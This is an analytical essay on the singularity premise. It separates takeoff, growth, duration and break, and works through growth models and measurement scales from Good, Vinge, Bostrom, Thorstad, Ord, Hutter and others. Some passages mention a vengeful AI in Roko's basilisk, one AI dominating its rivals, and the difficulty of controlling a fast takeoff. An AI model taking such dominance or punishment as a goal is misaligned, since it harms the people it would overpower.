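# The singularity as a premise: how to state, test and use the assumption of exponential AI growth after takeoff

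## What the premise says and where it comes from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) begins to improve itself, its abilities grow at a runaway pace, and human life changes beyond recognition. Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, in *Singularity Hypotheses*, describe it more loosely, as any event or period before the middle of this century in which accelerating technology transforms human civilization and perhaps human nature. Some writers argue that the singularity will come, while others assume it as a premise and ask what would follow. The singularity premise is that AI progress will reach a takeoff point, and that growth after that point will be exponential or faster and last long enough to end in a break in human history. The takeoff point is the moment from which AI systems' own work drives AI progress strongly enough to change its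 pace. Growth is exponential when the doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double, is constant.

The best-known argument that relies on such an assumption concerns simulated people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, starts from forecasts of enormous processing power (the number of elementary operations that computers can perform per second) and supposes that they are right. Later generations could then run a great many detailed simulations of people like their ancestors. If simulated people are conscious, most minds like ours may be simulated, and each of us has reason to suspect that our own mind is too. If computers never become powerful enough, nobody runs the simulations and the argument gives no ground for the suspicion. Bostrom's formal conclusion leaves open the possibility that almost no civilization develops the ability to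 run them. Claiming that we live in a simulation while ignoring that possibility treats the supposition as a fact.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea that a machine could set off its own improvement. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine would also design machines better than people can. Its successors would do the same, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. The process that drives the explosion is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones.

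Good's argument does not show that an explosion must follow once such a machine exists, though he thought this beyond question. Suppose the first successor gains ten points on some scale of intelligence, the next five, the next two and a half, and so on. Each machine is more intelligent than the last, but the total gain never reaches twenty points. In the passages that set out the argument, Good gave neither a growth rate nor a time for one round of improvement. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) states that an explosion may follow if the pace of self-improvement increases, a condition missing from Good's argument. Good, who offered the whole paper as speculation, also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century, but no one did.

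The word "singularity" has a separate history. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which his colleague John von Neumann spoke of technological progress approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought that von Neumann meant ordinary progress, and tied the word to superhuman intelligence instead. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), he argued that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, progress will be much faster and will include the creation of still more intelligent beings in still less time. He called this an "exponential runaway" and expected the next century to bring developments that people had thought were a million years away. Beyond that point, he thought, our old models of the world would be useless. He said he would be surprised if the event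 came before 2005 or after 2030.

"Exponential runaway" is a loose phrase. If each round of improvement brings the same percentage gain but takes less time than the last, the doubling time shrinks and growth is faster than exponential. Anders Sandberg points out in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that Vinge's essay contains no quantitative model. Vinge's story fits both a model in which growth merely accelerates and one in which it would reach infinity at a finite date.

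Vinge also listed possible causes other than AI. Computer networks might "wake up", people might merge with their machines, or biologists might raise human intelligence directly. Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, blames much of the confusion in the debate on the use of "singularity" for both artificial minds and amplified human ones. The singularity premise concerns only artificial minds.

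The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil supplied the premise's exponential curve and its dates, chiefly in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). His curve starts from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Vincent Müller's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reports Kurzweil's predictions that supercomputers would match the computing capacity of a human being by 2010, people would be able to upload their minds to computers by 2030, and the singularity would follow by 2045. Müller grants that people tend to underestimate exponential growth, but he sees an obvious weakness in equating intelligence with processing power. A chip that performs twice as many operations does not make the program on it twice as good at proving theorems or designing chips. This report therefore uses a separate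 term, capability, for what an AI system can do, as measured on tasks.

The goal of all three stories is superintelligence, an AI system more intelligent than any human being. Authors differ widely on how much more.

### Four claims inside one premise

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the singularity hypothesis requires implausible growth, but his *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) states it in a usable form, taken from Eden and colleagues. A singularity hypothesis is the claim that growth in a specified quantity will accelerate, and that this accelerated growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. Thorstad's quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents that improve themselves. Other authors use different quantities. Eden lists intelligence for Good, computations per second per dollar for Kurzweil, economic output for several economists, and, for the physicist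 Eric Chaisson, the rate at which energy flows through a system of a given size.

The middle part of this formula combines what starts the acceleration, what law it follows and how long it lasts. If we separate these, the premise contains four claims.

- Takeoff: at some point AI systems' own work drives AI progress strongly enough to change its pace.
- Growth: from then on the chosen quantity grows exponentially or faster.
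- Duration: the growth continues through several orders of magnitude, an order of magnitude being a factor of ten.
- Break: the growth ends in a change so deep that human affairs do not go on as before.

Each claim can be true while others are false, as Moore's law shows. Computing hardware doubled every two years for forty years, which is exponential growth by a factor of about a million. Human engineers were in charge throughout, and no takeoff preceded it. Computers changed daily life a great deal, but few people would say they had caused a break in human history by around 2010. Vinge described a similar outcome as the way his forecast might fail. People would never manage to automate the design work needed for better hardware, performance would level off, and the world would have very powerful computers in which nothing ever woke up.

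A break could also come without any acceleration. In a simple model that Sandberg traces to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises at a steady rate from a very low start. For a long time the machines all look stupid, and hardly anyone notices their progress. Then they pass through the narrow range between an ordinary person and a genius and keep improving. People would experience this as a sudden leap, although the rate of progress had never changed. Eden reports that Chaisson, by contrast, accepts acceleration and expects superintelligence but rejects the break, because on a cosmic scale he sees no reason to rank that step above earlier gains in complexity.

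Duration is the easiest claim to overlook. Suppose that capability doubles every six months after takeoff, and that growth stops after a year and a half. Takeoff and exponential growth have both occurred, and capability has increased eightfold. That may be a large gain for an economy, but advocates of the singularity have far more in mind. Thorstad cites Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who set their minimum at two to three orders of magnitude above the human level, and David Chalmers, who considers a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, and whatever drives the growth has to keep working through all of them, including the later ones, when the easy improvements may be gone.

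So an author who offers evidence for one of the four claims still needs evidence for the other three. A chart of chip performance, for instance, is evidence about the growth and its duration in the past, but not about whether AI systems will ever take over the research.

### Nine meanings of the word

Writers use one word for all of these claims, which makes them harder to keep apart. Sandberg finds nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature and remarks that many authors, including Vinge, combine several. The right-hand column below relates each meaning to the four claims.

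| Meaning in Sandberg's list | What happens | Relation to the four claims |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Growth, with no need for a takeoff |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of new and better technology | A broad form of takeoff, with or without AI |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Takeoff and growth |
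| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology produces a smarter-than-human intelligence | A level of ability, however it comes about |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future unpredictable | Break |
| Phase transition | New forms of organisation arise; AI may succeed humanity, for example | Break |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes | Growth, then a break through crisis |
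| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the point where it begins to slow | Conflicts with duration |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field reaches infinity in finite time | An extreme form of growth and duration |

A reader who checks an argument's sources should watch for the inflexion-point sense. An author who uses it expects growth to slow down after the singularity, so a quotation from that author cannot support an argument in which growth continues. Few people, if any, think infinite progress is plausible, according to Sandberg, yet the word "singularity" has led critics to assume that every singularity involves a mathematical infinity and to dismiss the subject as unphysical. Most authors use the word more loosely. The *AGI Safety Literature Review*, for example, uses it for a point where our models break down. Eden traces the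 metaphor to black holes, where an outside observer cannot see past the event horizon, and he notes that the breakdown may take a few hours in some accounts and decades in others.

Sandberg's nine meanings fall into three main groups: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. The singularity premise combines ideas from all three, which is one reason it is so easy to defend in one sense and then use in another.

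### Level, speed and concentration

Few thought experiments need the whole premise. They usually assume a level of power, a speed of growth, or the concentration of power in one system. Evidence against one of these assumptions may not weaken an argument that relies on another.

Bostrom's argument depends on computing power reaching a certain level, not on how fast it gets there. He gives 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ operations per second as one estimate for a human brain, and about 10⁴² for a computer with the mass of a large planet. The planet-mass computer is 10²⁵ times as fast as the higher brain estimate, a difference of about 83 doublings. These would take about 166 years if computing power doubled every two years, and more than four thousand if it doubled every fifty. Bostrom states that his argument needs no assumption about the time-scale and works just as well for someone who expects the process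 to take hundreds of thousands of years. An intelligence explosion would reach the required level sooner, but slow progress would also reach it as long as nothing stops it.

The speed of takeoff matters when an argument depends on how much time people have to react. Müller observes that the difficulty of controlling a superintelligence depends significantly on this speed. Vinge asked what would happen a month or two after the event, "or a day or two". If the same change took sixty years, governments could study it, make mistakes and correct them, and an argument that assumes they get one attempt would be much weaker. Sandberg's timescales range from those of computers through hardware development and human life to history, so an author who writes only "takeoff" leaves the intended timescale unclear.

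Concentration is about who has the power. Sandberg distinguishes a local singularity, in which a single entity or small group takes off, from a global one, in which the whole economy does. In the thought experiment known as Roko's basilisk, a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist but did not help create it. The story assumes an AI that no rival can restrain. A world of many evenly matched superintelligences would contain no such AI, even though it would have plenty of processing power.

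Fast growth can lead to concentration because it widens the gap between a leader and a follower. If two developers are on the same exponential curve and one is six months ahead, the leader's systems are about 19 percent more powerful with a doubling time of two years, but 64 times as powerful with a doubling time of one month. Concentration still requires that the follower cannot copy the leader's work or buy access to it, and an author who assumes one dominant AI has to argue for that separately.

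Which tests matter most depends on how an argument uses the premise, but there is a sensible order for them. The first step is to choose the quantity that is supposed to grow, because a trend in chips is no evidence about capability until someone has connected the two. One can then write down a growth law for that quantity and compute sizes and dates. The next step is to weigh the evidence for the law. Past acceleration and the prospect that AI will speed up AI research support it, while scarce inputs and physical limits count against it. Current measurements may show whether a takeoff has begun. The last step is to return to the arguments about simulated ancestors and the basilisk, and ask how much of the premise each one uses and how probable its conclusion remains after all the steps from the premise.

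## Deciding what is supposed to grow

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an AI system that writes software. It buys enough chips to double its processing power, and its engineers find a way to run the same system with half as many operations, which doubles its computational efficiency (the amount of work it does per operation). The company can now run 4,000 copies, so it has four times as much AI labour. But each copy, working alone, still solves and fails at the same problems as before. Its score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) has not changed, and neither has its intelligence in any ordinary sense. If the company repeated this every year, its AI labour would grow exponentially while the capability of its system stayed the same.

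The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, defines AI labour as processing power multiplied by efficiency. He points out that in some recent economic models of self-improving AI, efficiency is what grows, so they describe an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. These models may still give a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But someone still has to model an explosion of intelligence itself.

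Efficiency should be considered separately because it can change a great deal while the hardware stays the same, and a chart of chip speeds would show none of that change. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) cites an estimate that a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 computer would have matched the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The supercomputer Deep Blue reached that level a few years later, using vastly more processing power.

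General intelligence is the hardest candidate to measure, and Ord distinguishes two difficulties. First, people disagree about what intelligence is. The AI researcher François Chollet, for example, equates it with efficiency in learning new skills, so on his view a system that needs ten times the training data to reach the same score is less intelligent. Second, even if everyone agreed on how to rank all AI systems by intelligence, the ranking would not show how much more intelligent one system is than another, so we could not calculate a growth rate from it.

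*The Singularity*, Chalmers's reply to critics of his argument for an intelligence explosion, tries to do without a definition of intelligence. A reader who thinks intelligence is understanding can substitute "understanding" throughout, and the argument still holds. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure devised by humans would be biased towards humans. Chalmers answers that it would at least capture something humans care about. That is a fair answer if the question is whether machines will surpass us, but it does not help us work out how fast they will do so, because that depends on the numbers the measure gives.

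### What more processing power has bought

Thorstad objects to inferring growth in intelligence from growth in hardware. He holds that intelligence grows sublinearly in processing power, meaning that doubling the processing power less than doubles the intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. If intelligence had kept pace, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent in fifty years. He argues that anyone who accepts that figure has to explain what they mean by "intelligence", and why more of it would make a machine proportionately better at designing other machines.

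For evidence he turns to Thompson and colleagues, who collected records from five fields, some going back to the 1950s. They found that each tenfold increase in processing power went with a roughly constant gain:

- 242 points in chess and 246 in Go, on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another;
- a third of a degree Fahrenheit off the error of a three-day temperature forecast;
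- 6.7 points, on a scale from 0 to 100, in how closely a predicted protein structure matches the real one;
- 43 percentage points in the success rate of BP's exploratory offshore oil wells, after a correction for the fact that the easy sites were running out.

In each field, exponential growth in processing power produced linear gains. The American weather service, for instance, increased its processing power by about 48 percent a year. At that rate, it had roughly 50 million times as much in 2017 as in 1972. Over those years, the error of its three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees to 3.0.

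The evidence is better in some fields than in others. The protein figure rests on five data points, because very few of the research papers reported how much processing power they used, and the oil figure comes from a single company. The records end between 2017 and 2021 and cover narrow tasks. Thorstad adds that scaling laws, the formulas that relate a neural network's prediction error to its size, data and processing power, also show less than proportional returns.

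If intelligence in general followed the same pattern, the singularity premise would be hard to defend. Suppose that capability rises by one point with each tenfold increase in processing power, so that a computer with 10¹⁰ operations per second scores 10. Doubling the score would take 10²⁰ operations per second, and doubling it again would take 10⁴⁰. Bostrom's planet-mass computer, with about 10⁴², could support only these two doublings, while a thousandfold increase in capability takes about ten.

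### One chess record on several scales

Ord answers arguments of this kind, though he does not name Thorstad, by looking at how the Elo scale works. The statistical model behind it gives each player a strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths is the odds that one beats the other. An Elo rating is the logarithm of that strength, with constants chosen to match an older rating system, so adding points to a rating multiplies the odds. A lead of D points means odds of 10^(D/400) to 1, so a lead of 100 points means odds of about 1.8 to 1, or an expected score of 64 percent if a draw counts as half a win.

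According to Thompson and colleagues, chess programs gained an average of 37.6 Elo points a year between 1957 and 2019, while the processing power they used grew by 38 percent a year. The table applies these two averages to a program that improves for forty years and keeps playing against its original version.

| Years | Processing power (start = 1) | Elo points gained | Odds of beating the original | Share of points won |
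|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 25 | 376 | 9 to 1 | 89.7% |
| 20 | 630 | 752 | 76 to 1 | 98.7% |
| 30 | 15,700 | 1,128 | 660 to 1 | 99.85% |
| 40 | 394,000 | 1,504 | 5,750 to 1 | 99.98% |

The Elo column rises in a straight line. The odds grow exponentially, doubling about every 3.2 years. The share of points won hardly moves after the first twenty years. All three columns describe the same games, so whether chess programs improved exponentially depends on which column is used.

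The odds scale also shows where the sublinearity objection goes too far. Tenfold processing power is worth 242 points, which multiplies the odds by only about four, so the odds do grow sublinearly in processing power, as Thorstad says. But they still grow exponentially over time, doubling every 3.2 years while processing power doubles every 2.2. On this scale, exponential growth in capability does not require faster-than-exponential growth in hardware.

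People disagree about whether one of the scales is the right one. *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, concedes that anyone can turn a linear measure into an exponential one, or the reverse, but defends Elo as the natural measure of chess skill. Arpad Elo proposed it long before this debate, chess officials adopted it for human players, and the US Chess Federation divides them into classes that are each 200 points wide. An earlier post in the series had used the linear growth of chess ratings as evidence against an intelligence explosion. One reader, Sami Liedes, objected that we can only put players in order, and that any numbers we attach to them are arbitrary. Ed Felten, who wrote the posts, granted that this was arguably right for chess but thought that other tasks had a natural measure, such as the share of images that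 a recognition system gets wrong.

The officials' preference is weak evidence, because they needed a convenient way to classify human players, not a measure of how much a gain in skill would help a machine build a better machine. An advocate of the singularity who picks the odds scale because it gives an exponential curve has no better reason. An argument about self-improvement needs to measure how much faster a more capable system does AI research, and chess results cannot show that, whichever scale is used.

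The reply is weaker outside games. Thorstad invites his opponents to name measures that show consistent exponential growth, and the odds of winning are such a measure for chess and Go. For weather forecasts, the obvious alternative to the error in degrees is its reciprocal, which less than doubled between 1972 and 2017. One could invent a scale on which forecasts improved exponentially, but no statistical model of forecasting supports it, and a farmer worried about frost wants to know the error in degrees. The protein scale stops at 100, so a program that scores 90 can gain only ten more points.

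Playing strength in chess also has a limit, whether it is measured in Elo points or in odds. Princeton CITP imagines a player who makes a mistake in one move out of a hundred, in games of fifty moves. This player gets through about half of all games without a mistake, draws those against a perfect opponent, and so takes at least a quarter of the points. That puts the player no more than about 200 Elo points below perfection. The chess researcher Ken Regan placed perfect play at around 3,600 points, based on estimates of how often the best programs err. The best programs of early 2018 were rated around 3,400 to 3,500. At the historical rate of about 50 points a year, growth would end within a few years.

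### Measures that reach infinity

Growth is called singular if it would reach infinity at a finite date. Whether growth is singular doesn't depend on whether it is measured in Elo ratings or odds. Ord calls two measures "similar" if, whenever either of them grows without bound, the other does too, and a process that is singular on one measure is singular on every similar one. Suppose that a program's strength after t years is 10/(10 − t). It starts at 1, reaches 10 after nine years, 100 after 9.9 years and 1,000 after 9.99, and the formula would give infinity in year ten. The logarithm of the strength is only 0, 1, 2 and 3 at the same moments, but it also passes every number before year ten. Growth that is exponential on one measure may not be exponential on a similar one, because the logarithm of an exponential curve is a straight line.

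This helps a theorist more than it helps someone with ten years of data, because whether growth is singular depends on the formula's whole future course. Ord also expects real growth to stop at some finite level. An author who claims exponential growth, or faster growth that is not singular, still has to choose a scale and defend it.

When measures are not similar, one of them can go to infinity without anything remarkable happening. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, which engineers use to describe how long a machine runs before it goes wrong. If a system gets one task in 10 wrong and its error rate falls by one percentage point a month, it will fail once in 20 tasks after five months and once in 100 after nine. After ten months it will no longer fail. The mean time between failures will have gone to infinity on a definite date, along the kind of curve that people associate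 with a singularity, while reliability will have climbed steadily from 90 to 100 percent and stopped there. Physicists call this a coordinate singularity, an infinity that comes from the way we measure and disappears when we measure differently.

Ord applies the point to a popular measure of AI progress, the time horizon published by the research organisation METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in METR's test, but it might still be unable to go on learning, to learn from a few examples, or to come up with original ideas. Ord makes a similar point about processing power and efficiency. Much recent progress in AI comes from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, so unlimited processing power might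 do little for work that nobody knows how to grade.

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter had already constructed an infinity of this sort in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). In his example, perfect chess play has an intelligence I of 1, and a program's intelligence rises steadily from 0 to 1. If intelligence is measured as 1/(1 − I) instead, it becomes infinite when the program reaches perfect play. Hutter considers the original scale more plausible. On that scale, a perfect player is a thousand times as intelligent as one that scores 0.001, not infinitely more intelligent.

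Hutter's two scales also create a difficulty for Chalmers. To rule out the shrinking gains that could stall Good's explosion, Chalmers requires each generation of machines to exceed the one before by at least some fixed amount. Machines with intelligence 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on fail this condition, because their gains shrink towards zero. On the other scale the same machines score 2, 4, 8 and so on, and they meet the condition because every gain is at least 2. We therefore can't learn anything about the machines from the condition until someone fixes the scale.

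### Faster minds and more intelligent minds

Processing power might also explode without any gain in intelligence. To explore this case, Hutter imagines a society of software minds, such as human minds copied into computers, whose processing power grows rapidly. He asks what these minds, which he calls insiders, and the ordinary humans watching them, whom he calls outsiders, would each notice.

What the outsiders see depends on where the extra processing power comes from. In an inward explosion, machines turn a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers, until no arrangement of that matter could compute any faster. The outsiders soon lose touch, because if the insiders think a thousand times as fast as humans, an outsider's one-second remark lasts almost 17 minutes for them. The outsiders can record events and play them back slowly, but a day of events takes a thousand days to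 watch at a pace they can follow. Later, even their recorders are too slow, and the outsiders can measure only coarse physical properties of the computers. The insiders might slow down to talk to them, but a human brain can absorb only a limited amount of information. Brain implants would help only temporarily, since the artificial part would do more and more of the thinking until the biological part became unnecessary.

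Hutter adds an argument from information theory. An advanced society has good reason to compress its data, and perfectly compressed data look exactly like random noise. At the height of the explosion, the outsiders might therefore see only noise and have no reason to connect it with intelligence. In an outward explosion, the computers get no better but take up more and more matter. The outsiders compete with them for resources and lose, and can flee only until the computers spread too fast for anyone to escape. They would certainly notice this explosion, but only as an increase in size.

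The insiders' experience depends on how the society uses the extra power. If it speeds up all the minds and their virtual surroundings by the same factor, the insiders feel no change. They would notice the speedup only by looking at the outside world, where everything would seem to slow down and people would seem slower "but not dumber". If processing power went to infinity at a finite date, the insiders could live through an endless future in a finite amount of outside time.

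The society could also use the extra power to add more minds. No single mind would get faster or more intelligent, though the society as a whole might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant. But Hutter sees no clear sign that decisions get better as more individuals take part. He concludes that in both cases no individual insider would experience an intelligence explosion, even if one were taking place.

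If only the minds speed up and their surroundings do not, they can think longer about each thing they observe, and Hutter expects them to make better decisions. They also have to wait longer, by their own clocks, for each new piece of information, and there may be a limit to what any amount of thought can extract from the information they have. Some programs give better answers with more time, but on realistic learning problems many of them stop improving before they reach the best possible answer. Comparisons between animals also suggest that intelligence depends on more than speed, since humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs than worms, without simply being faster.

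Intelligence may also have an upper limit, unlike speed. Hutter and his colleague Shane Legg define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and their formula gives every agent a score between zero and one. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run, has the highest score. Agents near the limit could differ only in their speed and the information they have. Hutter doubts that humans are near the limit but cannot rule it out. He also allows that a tiny advantage near the limit might determine which agents survive.

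The thought experiment shows that speed can increase without intelligence increasing. The insiders notice nothing, but only in the special case where their surroundings speed up with them. AI systems that design chips for a real factory get faster while the factory does not. A speed explosion could also matter to the outsiders without raising intelligence. Ord observes that if AI made AI research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would happen every year, which could be dangerous even if the shape of the growth curve stayed the same. A speed explosion could therefore bring the break in human history that the singularity premise predicts, through far more thinking per year that is not necessarily better.

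### Growth in one quantity, conclusions about another

An argument fails if it proves growth in one quantity and then assumes the same growth in another. For example, someone might argue that processing power doubles every two years, so in twenty years it will rise about a thousandfold, machines will be a thousand times as intelligent, and no human will be able to outwit them. This argument gives no reason to think that intelligence grows in proportion to operations per second. To repair it, its author would need a conversion rate between processing power and performance. In chess, each tenfold increase in processing power adds 242 Elo points, so a thousandfold increase adds about 730 points, which gives odds of about 66 to 1 against an earlier program. A claim about persuasion or military planning would need similar data for those tasks.

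The switch is harder to spot when the two quantities are closely related. Thorstad finds one in Chalmers's original argument for the singularity, which cites the computing pioneer Alan Turing as evidence that a small advantage in the designer produces a large one in the design. Turing's advantage was a talent for designing machines, but the argument requires an advantage in intelligence. Many of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but still unable to design a computer. Self-improvement would also end after one round if a talent for design produced intelligent machines that lacked this talent.

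Critics can make the same mistake in reverse by raising an objection about capability against an argument that depends only on processing power. If Thorstad is right that more operations add little intelligence, Bostrom's simulations still require the same amount of processing power.

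## Choosing a growth law and working out the numbers

An author who has settled on a quantity A, such as processing power or a score for capability, still needs a rule for how fast it grows. Most models of self-improving AI use some version of one equation:

dA/dt = kA^m

The left side is how fast A rises. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the growth exponent m determines how much a gain in A speeds up the next one. If m is 0, a system that has become twice as capable improves no faster than before. If m is 1, it improves twice as fast, and if m is 2, four times as fast. Economists estimate m from the productivity of research, but the effects of a given value can be worked out by arithmetic.

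Rearranging the equation shows that a small gain dA takes the time dA/(kA^m). Adding up these times from A to 2A gives the length of one doubling, and each doubling takes 2^(1−m) times as long as the one before. When m is below 1, the doublings get longer and A rises only as a power of time, linearly for m = 0 and roughly as the square of time for m = ½. When m is 1, all doublings take equally long, so growth is exponential, with A = A₀e^(kt) and a doubling time of 0.693/k.

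When m is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last by a constant factor. The doubling times add up to a finite total, just as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … adds up to 1, so infinitely many doublings happen before the date t* = 1/((m − 1)kA₀^(m−1)). This is singular growth, and the curve is a hyperbola. The formula 10/(10 − t), which goes to infinity in year ten, is the case m = 2 with k = 0.1.

In the table, the first doubling always takes one year. A thousandfold rise means ten doublings, and a millionfold rise means twenty.

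| Growth exponent m | Length of each doubling (previous one = 1) | Thousandfold after | Millionfold after | Infinity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1,023 years | about a million years | never |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 75 years | 2,470 years | never |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 14 years | 42 years | never |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years | 20 years | never |
| 1.1 | 0.93 | 7.5 years | 11 years | 15 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 3.3 years | 3.4 years | 3.4 years |
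| 2 | 0.5 | just under 2 years | just under 2 years | 2 years |

Growth is slower than exponential at m = 0.9 and singular at m = 1.1, yet the thousandfold rise takes 14 years in the first case and seven and a half in the second. An argument that needs only this much growth can still hold if the exponent turns out to be on the other side of 1. The exponent matters much more for an argument that needs Bostrom's planet-mass computer, which is 10²⁵ times as fast as a human brain. That rise takes about 4,400 years at m = 0.9 and 15 years at m = 1.1.

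The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, worked out what happens when the exponent is just above 1. He wrote the exponent as (n + 1)/n and, with A and k both starting at 1, found the solution (n/(n − t))^n, which reaches infinity at t = n. For an exponent of 1.01, that is t = 100. At t = 10 this curve is at about 38,000 and the exponential is at 22,000. Anyone with only rough measurements from that period would find it hard to tell which curve they were on, although only the first reaches infinity in finite time.

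### An exponential need not be fast

Thorstad calculates that a thousandfold rise takes almost 350 years at 2 percent annual growth. If the quantity doubles every two years, the same rise takes 20 years. Both curves are exponential, so readers can't work out how long a rise will take unless the author also gives a doubling time.

Ed Felten, in the Princeton CITP series, argues that exponential growth does not imply an explosion of any kind. A savings account that pays 1 percent interest grows exponentially, but its owner never experiences a "wealth explosion". He thinks a high growth rate is not enough either. He estimates that computing power has grown about 60 percent a year, or roughly ten-billion-fold over several decades, and says that this has not fundamentally changed human existence. People value computing power for its benefits, such as better health, and each further doubling improves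 health less than the growth rate of chips would suggest.

The savings account example is a good reply to anyone who infers a break in history from the shape of a curve. Moore's law is a weaker example because human engineers drove it, while advocates of a singularity describe machines taking over the research.

Felten argues separately for that case by supposing that designing machines is like playing chess, where exponential growth in computing has brought a steady rise in Elo points. The speed of improvement is then proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, and intelligence grows like t log t, only slightly faster than linearly. A machine with an intelligence of 1,000 would improve only three times as fast as one with an intelligence of 10.

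This result depends on the Elo scale. If performance is measured by the odds of winning instead, ten times the processing power multiplied chess performance by about four, which corresponds to m = 0.6. Growth would then follow t^2.5, which is much faster than Felten's curve but still slower than any exponential in the long run. So his conclusion still holds on this scale, provided that machine design resembles chess. He thinks the resemblance is very plausible but admits that nobody knows, and he leaves the burden of proof with those who predict an explosion.

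### Solomonoff, Moravec and Bostrom

The first detailed model of an explosion concerned the price of computing. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined a community of computer scientists made up of humans and machines. Its size c starts at 1, when the machines are about to join. R is the yearly spending on new machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start. Two equations link them:

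- dc/dt = Rx: the community grows by as much computing power as the money buys.
- d(ln x)/dt = 0.173c: with the original community, computing power per dollar doubles every four years, and a community twice as large doubles it in two.

Together they give dc/dt = 0.087(c² − 1) + R. The squared term makes this close to the case m = 2 once c is large, and c reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive R. If a year's spending would buy machines equal to the whole human community at the starting price (R = 1), Solomonoff's date is 4.62 years away. It is 11.11 years away for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years away for R = 0.01. Cutting the spending to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the feedback.

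Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, and that ten thousand such machines would cost 100 million dollars forty years later. With spending of ten million dollars a year from then on, his equations reach infinity around 2036. He took this as a sign that the equations break down near that date, not as a literal forecast, but he thought the community would very likely grow a hundredfold by then. He worried about the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper exponentially, because past performance was the only ground for expecting this of technologies that nobody had yet discovered.

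Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, supplied the mathematics that Vinge's essay lacks. He assumed that each fixed addition to the world's knowledge W multiplies computer speed V by a fixed factor, so that V = e^W. If a constant number of people add to knowledge at a constant rate, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do all the work, at a rate proportional to their speed, speed grows hyperbolically. In the version he considered most realistic, people keep working at their old pace while computers add more and more, which gives dV/dt = V(1 + V). Growth is nearly exponential while V is small, because people do most of the work, and approaches dV/dt = V², the case m = 2, as V becomes large.

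The change from one regime to the other is a takeoff. V becomes infinite exactly one old Moore's-law doubling time after the computers begin to contribute as much as the people (V = 1). Moravec thought V = e^W "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. But when he weakened the assumption, for instance to V = e^√W, V still reached a singularity.

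Bostrom's best-known figures, from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), fit the same equation. As Thorstad reports them, the first doubling of intelligence takes 7.5 months, intelligence has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and the curve goes to infinity at month 18. A summary of Thorstad's paper, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the two assumptions behind these figures. The effort put into improving the system rises in proportion to its intelligence, and the difficulty of improving it, which Bostrom calls recalcitrance, is inversely proportional to its power.

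By themselves, these assumptions give dA/dt = kA². If that curve reaches infinity at 18 months, it first doubles at nine months, not 7.5. Both the 7.5-month doubling and the 18-month limit follow if outsiders also contribute a constant effort that equals the machine's own at the start and would by itself double intelligence every 18 months. This is Moravec's equation with a Moore's law doubling time of 18 months.

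Almost all the speed comes from the second assumption, that the difficulty falls. If the difficulty stays constant, with the same start and the same outside effort, growth settles into an exponential with a doubling time of 18 months, and the thousandfold rise takes more than thirteen years. Bostrom infers the falling difficulty from past progress in hardware and software, which he reads as a doubling of intelligence every 18 months. Thorstad rejects that reading because he thinks intelligence has grown much more slowly than hardware. A reader who agrees with Thorstad on this point can no longer derive the date, even if machines do take over the research.

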